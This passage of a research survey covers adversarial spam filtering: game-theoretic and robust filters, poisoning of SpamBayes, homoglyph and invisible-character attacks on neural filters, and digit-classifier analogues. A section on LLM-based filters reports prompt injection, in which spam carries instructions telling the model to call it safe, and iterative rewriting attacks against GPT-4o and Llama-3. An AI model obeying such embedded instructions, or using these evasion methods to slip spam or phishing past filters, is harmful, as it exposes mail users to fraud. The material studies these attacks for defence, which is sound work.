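| Nash logistic regression (2012) | 57–8 | 59–5 |
| Nash SVM (2012) | 65–2 | 71–2 |

The order of moves seems to have mattered little, since the best Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter on 16 blocks and lost on 14. The spammer's assumed goal mattered more. The filter that prepared for a purely destructive spammer lost to the Nash filter 57–2. The 2012 study also included a relative of FDROP whose opponent could delete up to 25 words from each spam message. This filter lost to the ordinary SVM 30–20, so preparing for deletions alone didn't help much with real changes in spam.

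These wins are limited evidence. They don't show how large the improvements were, and on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, the filters performed almost alike. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 messages, and an email provider has far more labelled mail than that. The Nash filters took up to 150 times as long to train as ordinary ones. The senders of this spam were not responding to these particular filters, and topics and products changed too, so some of the gain may come from weights that were less closely fitted to 400 old messages.

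Brückner and colleagues tested deliberate adaptation separately, with a simulated spammer who plays the Nash equilibrium. The numbers are F-measures, and 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Unaltered mail: logistic regression | Unaltered mail: Nash version | Altered mail: logistic regression | Altered mail: Nash version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
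| Researchers' mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter scored 0.033 worse than ordinary logistic regression when nobody attacked and only 0.013 better under attack. The trade-off was much more favourable on the mailing lists. However, the test may understate the danger to logistic regression, because the simulated spammer was responding to the Nash filter, and one who attacked logistic regression directly could have done more damage.

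The designer also has to guess how much spammers are willing to change their messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate this from the newest part of the training mail, but the value they set made almost no difference on that mail, although it mattered on later mail. With the value they chose, the modeled spammer added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message in the provider's collection and removed 31.2.

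### When the spammer has several equally good moves

If every change counts equally, the spammer can get "Order cheap pills" past the five-word filter with the fewest changes by disguising "cheap" and "pills", or by disguising "pills" and adding "meeting". Both take two changes, but the first leaves a score of 0.5 and the second 0.8. An optimistic designer assumes that the spammer will pick the second, which is closer to being blocked, while a pessimistic designer assumes the first.

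The "max" in the Stackelberg problem is the pessimistic assumption that, among equally good responses, the spammer picks the one worst for the filter. It has no effect in Brückner and Scheffer's simplified version, which leaves the spammer only one best response. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) allows several. Its simulated spammer chooses how often each word occurs in newly generated spam, and the filter trains on a mixture of real mail and this generated spam.

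They combined several TREC collections into 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, trained on the oldest 2,000 and tested on later mail year by year. Their filter was generally worse than logistic regression up to 2001 but better in later years. From 2003, it also beat Brückner and Scheffer's method for at least one of the seven amounts of generated spam they tried. That comparison favors their filter, because a designer has to choose the amount before seeing next year's mail. Adding generated spam equal to 5% or 7.5% of the real spam worked best, while 25% was the worst choice in every year but one.

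They found a similar pattern in more than three million Amazon reviews of phones and accessories, some of them fake. The older method did better from 2004 to 2006, and theirs did better for every amount of generated data from 2012 to 2014. But the results depended heavily on where the program started its search, and the most reliable starting point was generated spam that resembled real messages.

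One reason is that nothing stopped the simulated spammer from producing nonsense. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message claiming that the reader's account has been compromised. The researchers used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each version of the message into a list of numbers, then compared the directions of these lists, with 1 meaning the same direction. A rewording that said the account was "in danger" had a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters scored only 0.735 but evaded the filter better, so an unrestricted spammer would choose it even though nobody would respond to such a message.

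The 2025 model therefore requires altered spam to stay above a minimum similarity to the original, such as 0.9. On average, it performed better than the unrestricted model. The right minimum is hard to know because a designer rarely has both the original and altered versions of a spam message. Random letters scored 0.735, which is quite high for a message with no meaning, so the measure does not separate sense from nonsense as sharply as one would like.

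Pessimistic problems are harder to compute than optimistic ones because they have three layers. The designer minimizes a maximum taken over the solutions of another minimization. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, replace this with a smooth approximation and update the filter and the spammer's response together in small steps. They report competitive results on spam, among other tests. However, their theoretical guarantee assumes that the spammer's objective is convex, so that a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Benfield and colleagues proved in 2024 that the spammer's objective in their own model is not convex, so the guarantee does not cover that model.

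### Swapping one word for another

A filter can be easy to evade if it relies on too few words. Suppose "pills" and "tablets" usually appear in the same spam messages. A training method that favours few words may keep "pills" and drop "tablets", since the second word adds almost no accuracy. If the spammer then replaces "pills" with "tablets", the filter loses the evidence from "pills" and gains none from "tablets".

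Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, use the term "feature cross-substitution" for replacing a word with another of similar meaning. They point out that the usual measures of the spammer's effort don't account for it. If effort is measured by the number of words that change, replacing "pills" with "tablets" counts as two changes, one word removed and one added, while disguising "pills" counts as one. Yet the swap is a single easy edit for the spammer, and the reader sees nothing odd.

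The remedy groups words that can replace each other and treats swaps within a group as easier for the spammer. The program then searches for the weights that work best against such a spammer. It still penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which favours a short vocabulary, but dropping "tablets" now also counts against the filter because the spammer can use that word to avoid detection. The program keeps the word if this harm outweighs the benefit of a shorter list.

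This is again a Stackelberg problem, but each feature is either 0 or 1. Li and Vorobeychik write it as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Including every possible attack from the start would be impractical, so the method begins with a few. It finds the best weights against those, works out the best attack on the resulting filter, adds that attack to the list and solves the problem again. In tests on spam and handwritten digits, this did significantly better than several earlier defences. However, the defence needs a good list of equivalent words, and a spammer may know a synonym that the designer left out.

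### Retraining on generated attacks

The exact method becomes slow on large problems and works only for linear filters. Li and Vorobeychik therefore also developed a simpler procedure, RAD, that works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train a filter on the original mail.
2. Attack the filter with every spam message in the training set.
3. Add the altered messages to the training set, labelled as spam, and train again.
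4. Repeat until the attacks produce nothing new.

In the five-word filter, the first round might produce spam padded with "meeting". Retraining makes that word less useful to the spammer, so the next round might use "attached" instead. The earlier examples stay in the training set, so retraining on "attached" doesn't erase what the filter learned about "meeting". In Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, each new model learned only from the latest round.

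If the procedure stops, the training set contains the spammer's best response to the final filter for every original message. It also contains the attacks from earlier rounds, whose losses can only add to the total. The training loss is therefore at least as large as the loss the spammer can cause, so a small training loss limits the damage. This guarantee covers only the training messages and the kind of attack the designer simulated.

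RAD did nearly as well as the exact method in the tests and handled much larger problems. Li and Vorobeychik also report that their approach still worked when the designer's model of the attacker was somewhat wrong. They consider a single round of retraining too weak, whether on new mail or on generated attacks. Lowd and Meek's test succeeded with only one round, but their spammer apparently kept using the old word lists.

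### Choosing between filters at random

A spammer who can predict a filter's verdict can write messages that get past it, so a designer might keep two filters and pick one at random for each message. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out when randomizing helps.

They first proved that a single filter offers little secrecy. If the designer could learn it efficiently from labelled mail, an attacker can learn a close copy from its verdicts in the same way. This doesn't contradict Lowd and Meek's finding that working out an entire filter can be extremely hard, because the attacker's copy only has to agree with the filter on nearly all typical messages.

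With two filters, let p be the probability of using the less accurate one and Δ the share of messages on which they disagree. The best single copy then has an error rate of

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

This is largest at p = ½. However, using the less accurate filter more often also adds ordinary mistakes. If the two filters have error rates ε₁ and ε₂, with ε₁ the higher, and β is the importance of misleading the attacker on a scale from 0 to 1, the designer should choose p = ½ when

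β × Δ > (1 − β) × (ε₁ − ε₂)

When the inequality is reversed, the designer should always use the more accurate filter. The best choice does not shift gradually between the two policies, because both the benefit and the loss grow in proportion to p until p reaches ½.

For example, two filters might have error rates of 5% and 3% and disagree on 6% of messages. If β is 0.5, the left side is 3% and the right side is 1%, so the designer should randomize. The attacker's copy is then wrong 3% of the time, and the filter's own error rate rises from 3% to 4%. If β is 0.1, the left side is 0.6% and the right side is 1.8%, so the designer should use only the better filter.

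The example also shows that two very accurate filters can't differ much, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. In tests on the Enron email collection, Vorobeychik and Li divided the words between two filters and chose between them at random. This made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded with more training mail because the two filters became more alike.

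In models of the attacks themselves, choosing randomly between two filters was always best against highly targeted attacks, while using only the better filter was usually best against indiscriminate ones. Bulk spam seems closer to an indiscriminate attack. If a message can get past one of the two filters, about half the copies still get through under random selection, which may be enough for a spammer who sends millions.

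### When spammers supply the training mail

Generated attacks depend on the designer's guesses about the spammer. Learning from new mail avoids that guesswork, but it lets the spammer write some of the training examples. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured how much damage this could do to SpamBayes in an organization that regularly retrains on all the mail it receives, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They used the attack that Huang and colleagues also describe, in which spam full of dictionary words raises the spam scores of ordinary words.

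SpamBayes bases a word's score on the same ratio that Karlberger and colleagues used, the word's frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 5 spam and 50 legitimate messages. Its score is 0.1%/(0.1% + 1%), or about 0.09. Now 101 attack messages arrive, all containing "invoice". The word is in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68. A word that was in 500 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages barely moves, from 0.20 to 0.23. So the attack works mainly through the less common words. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which this calculation leaves out.)

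Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from the TREC 2005 collection. They used one list of 98,568 dictionary words and another of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussions. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and the researchers considered it unusable.

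The attack was larger than 1% of the messages might suggest, because each attack message contained tens of thousands of words. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original training mail combined. A limit on message length would make this version of the attack much harder, although an attacker could use a shorter list of well-chosen words.

A more focused attack tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. With 300 attack messages added to a training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target message changed the filter's verdict on 12 of the 20 target messages.

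One of the two defences Nelson and colleagues tested, which Huang and colleagues also describe, trains small filters with and without each new message and compares their errors on 50 other emails. Every dictionary message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages added more than 4.4. A cutoff between these numbers caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. The defence failed against the focused attack because the damage appears only when the target message arrives, and the 50 test emails don't include it.

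The other defence resets the filter's two thresholds after each round of training. Poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so higher thresholds might still separate them. With this defence, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort that mail themselves.

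## Do neural and language-model filters withstand altered words?

Most of the filters described so far score whole words, so a disguised word adds nothing to the total. Many newer filters are neural networks that split words into pieces and interpret each piece in context. Such a filter may still block "Order cheap p1lls" if the pieces of "p1lls" or the other words indicate spam.

### How a disguised word breaks up

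Google's BERT (2018) has a vocabulary of about 30,000 subword pieces, including common words, fragments of words and single characters. The tokenizer takes the longest piece that matches the beginning of a word, then repeats this with the rest. This keeps common words whole but splits rare or misspelled ones into several pieces.

Suppose an invented vocabulary contains "pills", "pi", "ll" and every single character:

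| Version of the word | What the reader sees | Pieces the filter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | pills | pills |
| "1" in place of "i" | p1lls | p + 1 + ll + s |
| Invisible character after "pi" | pills | pi + invisible character + ll + s |
| The same, if the tokenizer first deletes invisible characters | pills | pills |

BERT's standard tokenizer deletes most invisible characters. RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) and GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) tokenize the bytes that encode the text, so they can represent any character, including invisible ones, which they normally keep.

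The network turns each piece into a list of numbers, then repeatedly adjusts that list using the pieces around it. The fragment "ll" means little by itself, but the other words in "Order cheap p1lls online, no prescription needed" still point to an illegal pharmacy. BERT's original training prepares it to use this context because the training consisted largely of guessing hidden pieces from their surroundings. The advantage shrinks when the message is short or the spammer disguises most of the words.

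### One altered letter in a text message

Text messages are a hard test because they offer little context. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained seven filters on text messages from 2012 to 2024 and attacked the filters with altered spam. For the visible changes, they altered at most one character per word, and only in the 500 words most common in spam. They did not alter links or phone numbers.

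The table gives the share of spam caught. Random forest and LightGBM both combine many decision trees. Like the SVM, they used a bag of words. The CNN scans short runs of words, the LSTM processes words in order, and fastText is a simple neural classifier from 2016. Other people had trained and published the RoBERTa filter.

| Filter | Unaltered | Letter inserted | Lookalike such as "1" for "l" | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
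|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 76.8% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Random forest | 61.7% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| LightGBM | 62.8% | 8.9% | 9.2% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| CNN | 85.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 70.7% | 70.9% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7% | 86.0% | 72.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

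The SVM, random forest and LightGBM stayed below 20% under every attack, including several not in the table. BERT lost only a few points to visible changes but more than half of its detections to homoglyphs. Most of the difference between BERT's last two columns probably comes from how its tokenizer treats invisible characters. RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps those characters, did equally badly in both columns.

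Altering words can also make spam easier to catch. Another published filter based on BERT caught 78.3% of the unaltered spam and 89.0% after the researchers inserted letters, perhaps because it treated odd fragments as evidence of spam.

The size of these drops is uncertain. On the main test set, with 5,000 spam messages, the SVM caught 90.5% of the spam and RoBERTa only 68.2%. The attack tests supposedly used a random sample of 300 of those messages, which should have given similar starting figures but did not. The published percentages also fit a sample of 392, not 300. Comparing attacks on the same filter is safer than comparing them with the results for unaltered messages.

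Salman and colleagues tested whether the altered characters survive delivery. They sent ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and its successor, RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the control characters that reverse the order of displayed text. The test used one SIM card in one country, so other networks may remove or replace these characters.

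They also tested three phone apps that filter spam, Mezo, SMS Shield and VeroSMS. The apps caught between 78% and 90% of the unaltered spam, but only 40% to 46% of the messages with invisible characters or homoglyphs. Filters in actual use therefore don't seem to do better than published models, at least for these three products.

### Training on disguises and combining filters

Salman and colleagues then retrained BERT with altered copies of some spam messages. This resembles Li and Vorobeychik's RAD procedure, but with only one round. With examples of every attack in the training data, BERT caught 99.5% of the spam with homoglyphs. It blocked 0.82% of legitimate messages, up from 0.30%. The 99.5% may be too high, because the altered copies may have come from the test set. The paper gives their source as the training set in one place and the test set in another.

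A stricter experiment trained BERT with only two kinds of alteration, inserted letters and invisible characters. BERT then caught at least 96% of the spam with other visible changes. Its catch rate for homoglyphs rose from 41.3% to 79.7%, about 20 points below the rate achieved by training on homoglyphs. Training on misspellings in Latin letters evidently transfers well to other misspellings but less well to letters from another alphabet. A designer could avoid much of this problem by converting homoglyphs to Latin letters before the filter runs.

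Another defence combines filters that split text differently, because an altered word that gets past one may not get past the others. Together, fastText, the LSTM and the partly hardened BERT caught 88.6% of the homoglyph spam when any one of them could block a message, but only 48.6% when two of the three had to agree.

The "any one" rule also adds up the mistakes of all three filters, and it blocked 2.94% of legitimate messages. If 5% of all messages were spam, about 36% of the messages this combination blocked would be legitimate (calculated from the published error rates), compared with 14% for the fully hardened BERT. With all seven filters and the original BERT, the rule blocked 11.36% of legitimate messages and caught less of the homoglyph spam than the three-filter version.

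### Heavier changes in email

Not every filter of BERT's type matches its good results with misspelled text messages. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked six neural email filters. Five were networks they had trained from scratch with whole words as tokens, and the sixth was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT from 2019. They used mail from SpamAssassin's public collection, Enron and TREC 2007, and published the Enron results in most detail.

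To choose which words to attack, they gave each word alone to the LSTM filter and recorded how strongly the word indicated spam. They used the resulting list against all six filters. The character attacks changed about 30% of the letters in each chosen word. The table gives accuracy on the Enron mail, except for the last column, which covers 1,000 emails written by GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI released in 2022.

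| Filter | No attack | Letters inserted | Words replaced by an unknown token | Synonyms | Mail written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 64.4% | 55.4% | 96.3% | 45.6% |
| Dense network | 98.4% | 79.4% | 81.1% | 96.8% | 32.2% |
| CNN | 98.9% | 77.1% | 88.8% | 97.1% | 39.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 79.9% | 76.3% | 97.4% | 39.8% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 96.6% | 39.6% |
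| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 63.7% | 55.4% | 93.8% | 71.0% |

A filter that gave every Enron email the same label could score 52%, so 55.4% is close to useless. Inserted letters reduced DistilBERT's accuracy by about 34 points, but lowered the spam detection rate of Salman and colleagues' BERT by only two points. The email attack changed more letters per word and targeted the words with the strongest effect. The researchers had also removed punctuation, numbers and common words and reduced the remaining words to their stems. If they did this for DistilBERT too, as their description suggests, they removed much of the sentence structure that such a model uses.

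The choice of words mattered as much as the kind of change. When the researchers chose words by the weights of an attention layer (the part of a network that controls which words it combines), inserting letters reduced the LSTM's accuracy only to 95.9%. Substituting synonyms did little damage, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonyms.

These figures don't directly measure how much spam would be delivered. Hotoğlu and colleagues also altered legitimate emails, which a spammer cannot do. Their paper is also inconsistent about which error count is missed spam and which is blocked legitimate mail, so only accuracy is safe to compare.

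Adding a sentence from legitimate mail to each spam message, a version of the good word attack, did less harm than inserting letters. The LSTM's accuracy stayed at 98.4%, and DistilBERT's fell to 92.2%. (Some of the published results for the other filters are duplicates or seem to have the wrong label.)

The emails from GPT-3.5, half spam and half legitimate, were new messages rather than disguised versions of older ones, so they don't test resistance to altered words. Five of the filters did worse than chance on them. These filters had trained on Enron mail, so they had probably learned what Enron's correspondence looks like and had trouble with mail from elsewhere. DistilBERT may have done better because of its earlier training on general text.

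### Text added at the start

The position of added words does not affect a bag-of-words filter, but it can greatly affect a neural one. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained GPT-2 and BERT to filter the Enron collection and the Ling-Spam mailing-list collection. They then used an SVM to find words that made spam look legitimate and added them to the spam in different places, without disguising any words.

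For the Enron mail they found 11 such words, mostly names. The table shows how much spam each model missed after its second pass through the training data:

| Position of the 11 words | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Not added | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Start of the message | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% |
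| End of the message | 5.4% | 2.8% |

Turning the words into a sentence produced a similar pattern. Tang and Li suggest that text at the beginning influences how the models interpret the rest. This explanation fits GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, better than BERT, which uses the text on both sides of each piece.

A simpler explanation may be that the filters used only the first 32 tokens of each email. Rare names split into several tokens each, so 11 of them could fill most of that space and push the advertisement out. Words at the end of a longer email would fall outside the limit and have no effect. Tang and Li didn't add neutral words for comparison, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the limit is the cause, allowing a longer input would remove much of the weakness.

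### Rewritten messages and embedded instructions

A large language model can also filter mail without any training on spam. The designer gives it the message along with a prompt, which is a request to classify the message. Spammers can then change the message in three ways. They can disguise a single word such as "pills", rewrite the whole message to make the same offer in less suspicious language, or add text telling the model to call the message safe. The last method, called prompt injection, works only if the model treats the added text as a command.

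Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, compared these methods on GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) and Llama-3-70B (Meta, 2024). Their own attack uses language models to work out why the filter blocked a message, rewrite it and check that the meaning is still similar. If the filter blocks the new version, the attack tries again, up to eight times. The table gives the share of spam that each attack got past the model, counting only messages the model had detected before they were altered, for a set of text messages and a second public spam collection.

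| Attack | GPT-4o: text messages | GPT-4o: second collection | Llama-3: text messages | Llama-3: second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Embedded instructions | 0% | 0.7% | 38.1% | 67.3% |
| Rewriting with feedback | 51.5% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 61.3% |

Small changes rarely worked on these models, though the test did not cover homoglyphs or invisible characters separately. The two models responded very differently to instructions embedded in the message. Sultana and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's training, which gives the designer's instructions priority over text in the message.

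The rewriting results probably overstate the danger. Many rewrites replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. A spammer would have to put real ones back, and the experiment doesn't show how many messages would still get through after that. A simpler version of the attack got up to 75% of the spam past Llama-3, but many of its messages contained only fragments of the original, even though the automatic check had accepted them as similar.

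Genuine rewrites are hard to detect because they look like ordinary writing. One defence blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. When set to flag 1% of normal messages, it missed at least 91% of the spam rewritten with feedback. Another defence uses a model to paraphrase each message before classifying it, but this restored the correct verdict for only 16% to 25% of these rewrites. Embedded instructions are much easier to find, and a language model prompted to look for manipulation detected every one that had got spam past Llama-3.

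*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025) and Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. The models classified 95%, 94% and 88% of them correctly. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails that all three had caught, using professional language but keeping the same requests. Of the 189 usable rewrites, GPT-4o missed 4.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% and Grok-3 missed none. These rates are far lower than Sultana and colleagues', probably in part because this attack did not use the filter's verdict to try again.

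Hasan and colleagues added six different instructions to each rewritten email, which made two of the models more accurate. GPT-4o then missed 1.1% of the emails and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9%, but Grok-3's misses rose from zero to 1.6%. An instruction to classify an email as safe is unusual in a business letter, so it may have served as further evidence of phishing.

In a separate test, they added one instruction to all 1,000 original phishing emails. Grok-3 missed 12.3%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. Those rates include any emails the models would have missed anyway, so they overstate the instruction's effect. The study didn't test deliberate homoglyphs.

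### Do the rewrites work on other models?

A spammer often won't know which model a filter uses. Sultana and colleagues first tested an attack that used GPT-4o to write the messages and Llama-3 to filter them. It succeeded with 53.1% of the text messages and 47.8% of the second collection, about as often as when GPT-4o was also the filter. But the attacking program still had access to Llama-3's verdict after each attempt.

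They also tested the successful rewrites on a separate classifier that had played no part in the attack. Of the rewrites that had got past GPT-4o, it missed 86.3% of the text messages and 99.3% of the messages from the second collection. But as a share of all the spam that GPT-4o had originally caught, the attack got only about 44% of the text messages and 47% of the second collection past both models. The separate classifier was also weaker to begin with, catching only about 90% of unaltered spam, and the missing links and phone numbers would make detection harder for any model.

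Writing a message this way with GPT-4o cost about seven cents. That would be expensive if every recipient needed a different version, but a spammer can reuse a successful message until filters start to detect it.

### How much legitimate mail the models block

A filter that resists disguised words is of limited use if it blocks too much legitimate mail. When Hasan and colleagues tested language models on 170 legitimate English emails, Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 2.4%, GPT-4o 10.0% and Grok-3 24.1%. Grok-3 had missed none of the rewritten phishing emails, perhaps partly because it readily classified mail as phishing. Tang and Li's BERT filter blocked about 1% of legitimate mail in a different collection, the Enron emails, but it had been trained on similar messages.

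When the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, the average false positive rate rose sharply, to 13.7% for GPT-4o, 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 43.3% for Grok-3. Each language had only nine phishing emails, too few to estimate reliably how much phishing the models would catch.

The wording of the prompt also changed the balance between the two errors. In a test on 180 legitimate and 20 phishing emails, GPT-4o with a short prompt caught all the phishing, and 76% of the emails it flagged were phishing. With a prompt that listed warning signs, that share fell to 58%. The smaller differences in this test are unreliable, because some of the published detection rates, such as 97.5%, are impossible with 20 phishing emails.

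## Why are the same defences tested on handwritten digits?

Researchers have tested FDROP, Dekel and Shamir's method, and Li and Vorobeychik's defence against word swaps on handwritten digits as well as on spam. The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier gets 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The strokes are bright and the background is black, with a value of 0.

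MNIST has ten classes and a spam filter has two, so researchers often use only two digits, such as 3 and 7. They treat one as spam and the other as legitimate mail.

### How a pixel stands in for a word

A linear classifier for 3s and 7s works like the five-word filter. Training gives a positive weight to pixels that are usually bright in a 3 and dark in a 7, and a negative weight to pixels with the opposite pattern. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight and adds up the results, so a black pixel contributes nothing, just like an absent word.

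| Spam filter | Digit classifier |
|---|---|
| The message contains a word | A stroke covers a pixel |
| The spammer disguises "pills" | The opponent blackens a pixel typical of a 3 |
| The spammer adds "meeting" | The opponent brightens a pixel typical of a 7 |
| The filter delivers the spam | The classifier labels the 3 as a 7 |

Digits are useful mainly because people can see at once which strokes the opponent removed and whether the digit is still readable. A list of 50 deleted features is hard to judge. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) starts its digit experiment by showing some unaltered digits.

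The data are also public, come with a fixed division into training and test images, and contain no private correspondence. *AdversariaLib* (2016) describes an open-source library for attacking classifiers, which includes a ready-made example with 3s and 7s.

Researchers also hope that a method that works on both digits and mail isn't tuned to the quirks of text. However, the ranking of methods can differ between the two tasks. Dekel and colleagues' methods clearly beat FDROP on digits but only matched it on Spambase.

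### Turning a 3 into a 7

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used digits to illustrate an attack and then measured it on a real security task. For the illustration, they trained a linear SVM on 100 images and altered an image of a 3 that it had classified correctly. The attack could change the image by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, with each pixel ranging from 0 to 255. That is enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, or to change all 784 pixels by about 6 levels each.

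The attack used gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. With a linear classifier, the weights give this direction, so it stays the same at every step. The SVM soon labelled the image as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one, because the attack had removed enough of the features the SVM used to identify a 3.

A second version of the attack also favoured images close to real 7s. It looked for the image x that minimizes

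g(x) − λ × (closeness of x to known 7s)

where g(x) is the classifier's score and λ sets how much the resemblance counts. With λ at 10, the result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Biggio and colleagues call this addition mimicry. A spammer would do something similar by making the whole message resemble real legitimate mail, instead of adding only the words with the most negative weights. Mimicry didn't help against the linear SVM, because the attack needed more changes to reach the same score.

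It was more useful in the main experiment, on PDF files that carry malicious software. The features were counts of about 100 keywords in each file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords but may break the file by removing them, so the simulated attacker could only add them. The researchers set each classifier to block 0.5% of harmless files. After 5 to 10 keywords were added, the linear SVM missed nearly all the malicious files.

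Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, mainly because the first attack was poor at finding their weaknesses. Their scores barely changed in response to small changes in most of the malicious files, so gradient descent had no slope to follow and stopped early. Adding mimicry gave the attack a direction to follow, and the attack then evaded the networks far more often.

The PDF experiment measured how often the attack works. The researchers use the digit example, which they call a toy, to show what the attack does to a single image.

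### A few large changes or many small ones

Demontis and colleagues also used digits alongside security tasks. They treated 9 as the malicious class and 8 as the legitimate one, and the attacker tried to get a 9 classified as an 8. They compared two ways of limiting the attacker.

One limit applies to the total amount of change. The attacker then does best to alter a few pixels a lot, which leaves specks on the image. The other limit applies to the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image. It allows more total change when the change is spread over many pixels, so the attacker makes many small changes, which slightly blur the whole image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 1 gives a distance of 1. Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives the same distance, although the total change is ten times as large.

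Their spam and PDF tests used only the first kind of attack, the one that suits a spammer.

An example shows why each limit needs its own penalty on the weights. Suppose classifier A gives four pixels weights of 2, 0, 0 and 0, while classifier B gives each a weight of 1. The table shows how far an attacker can lower each classifier's score. Its last row adds the case where every pixel may change a little.

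| Limit on the attacker | Score reduction for A | Score reduction for B | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change of 1 | 2 | 1 | largest absolute weight |
| Straight-line distance of 1 | 2 | 2 | √(Σ wᵢ²) |
| Change of 0.1 in every pixel | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 × Σ \|wᵢ\| |

If the total change is limited, the attacker puts all of it into the pixel with the largest weight, so B is safer because its weights are even. If every pixel can change a little, the attacker can exploit all the weights at once, and A is safer because three of its weights are zero.

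The matching penalty follows from the hinge loss. Suppose an opponent has a total budget of c to spend on altering the training examples. Each unit of change can move an example's score by at most the amount in the formula, such as the largest absolute weight, and the loss can't rise by more than the score moves. The total loss therefore rises by at most c times that amount. If some example is already on the wrong side of the threshold, the opponent can spend the whole budget on it and cause exactly this increase. Training against the worst case is then the same as minimizing

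(ordinary hinge loss) + c × (largest absolute weight)

The other two limits use the square root or the sum of absolute weights instead of the largest weight. FDROP's opponent is stronger in one respect, because it gets a separate budget for each message instead of one for all of them.

The argument does not account for a pixel's maximum brightness. Demontis and colleagues set the limits in their digit example at 2,000 for total change and 250 for distance. If these are grey levels, an attacker under the first limit had to alter at least eight pixels to use all of it, while an attacker under the second could change all 784 pixels by about 9 levels each. A spammer faces a similar limit, because disguising "pills" removes it from a message only once, and the spammer then has to disguise another word.

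Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, studied an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. Their defence first converts the image to a sparse form, in which most of the numbers are zero, and it worked on the MNIST digits. This kind of attack is a poor model for spam filtering, because spammers can't change every word slightly.

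### Deleting pixels at random

The opponent in these examples chooses what to change. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* instead describes training classifiers to handle random deletion. This training cut the errors of logistic regression by 60% when half the pixels were missing. The reductions were smaller, 40% and 47%, with two other loss functions.

The simplest of the three measures, the squared difference between the score and the correct label, shows how the method can average over infinitely many damaged copies without making any. Let q be the probability that a feature disappears. The method scales up the remaining features so that the average score stays the same. The average loss on one example is then

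(w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) × Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

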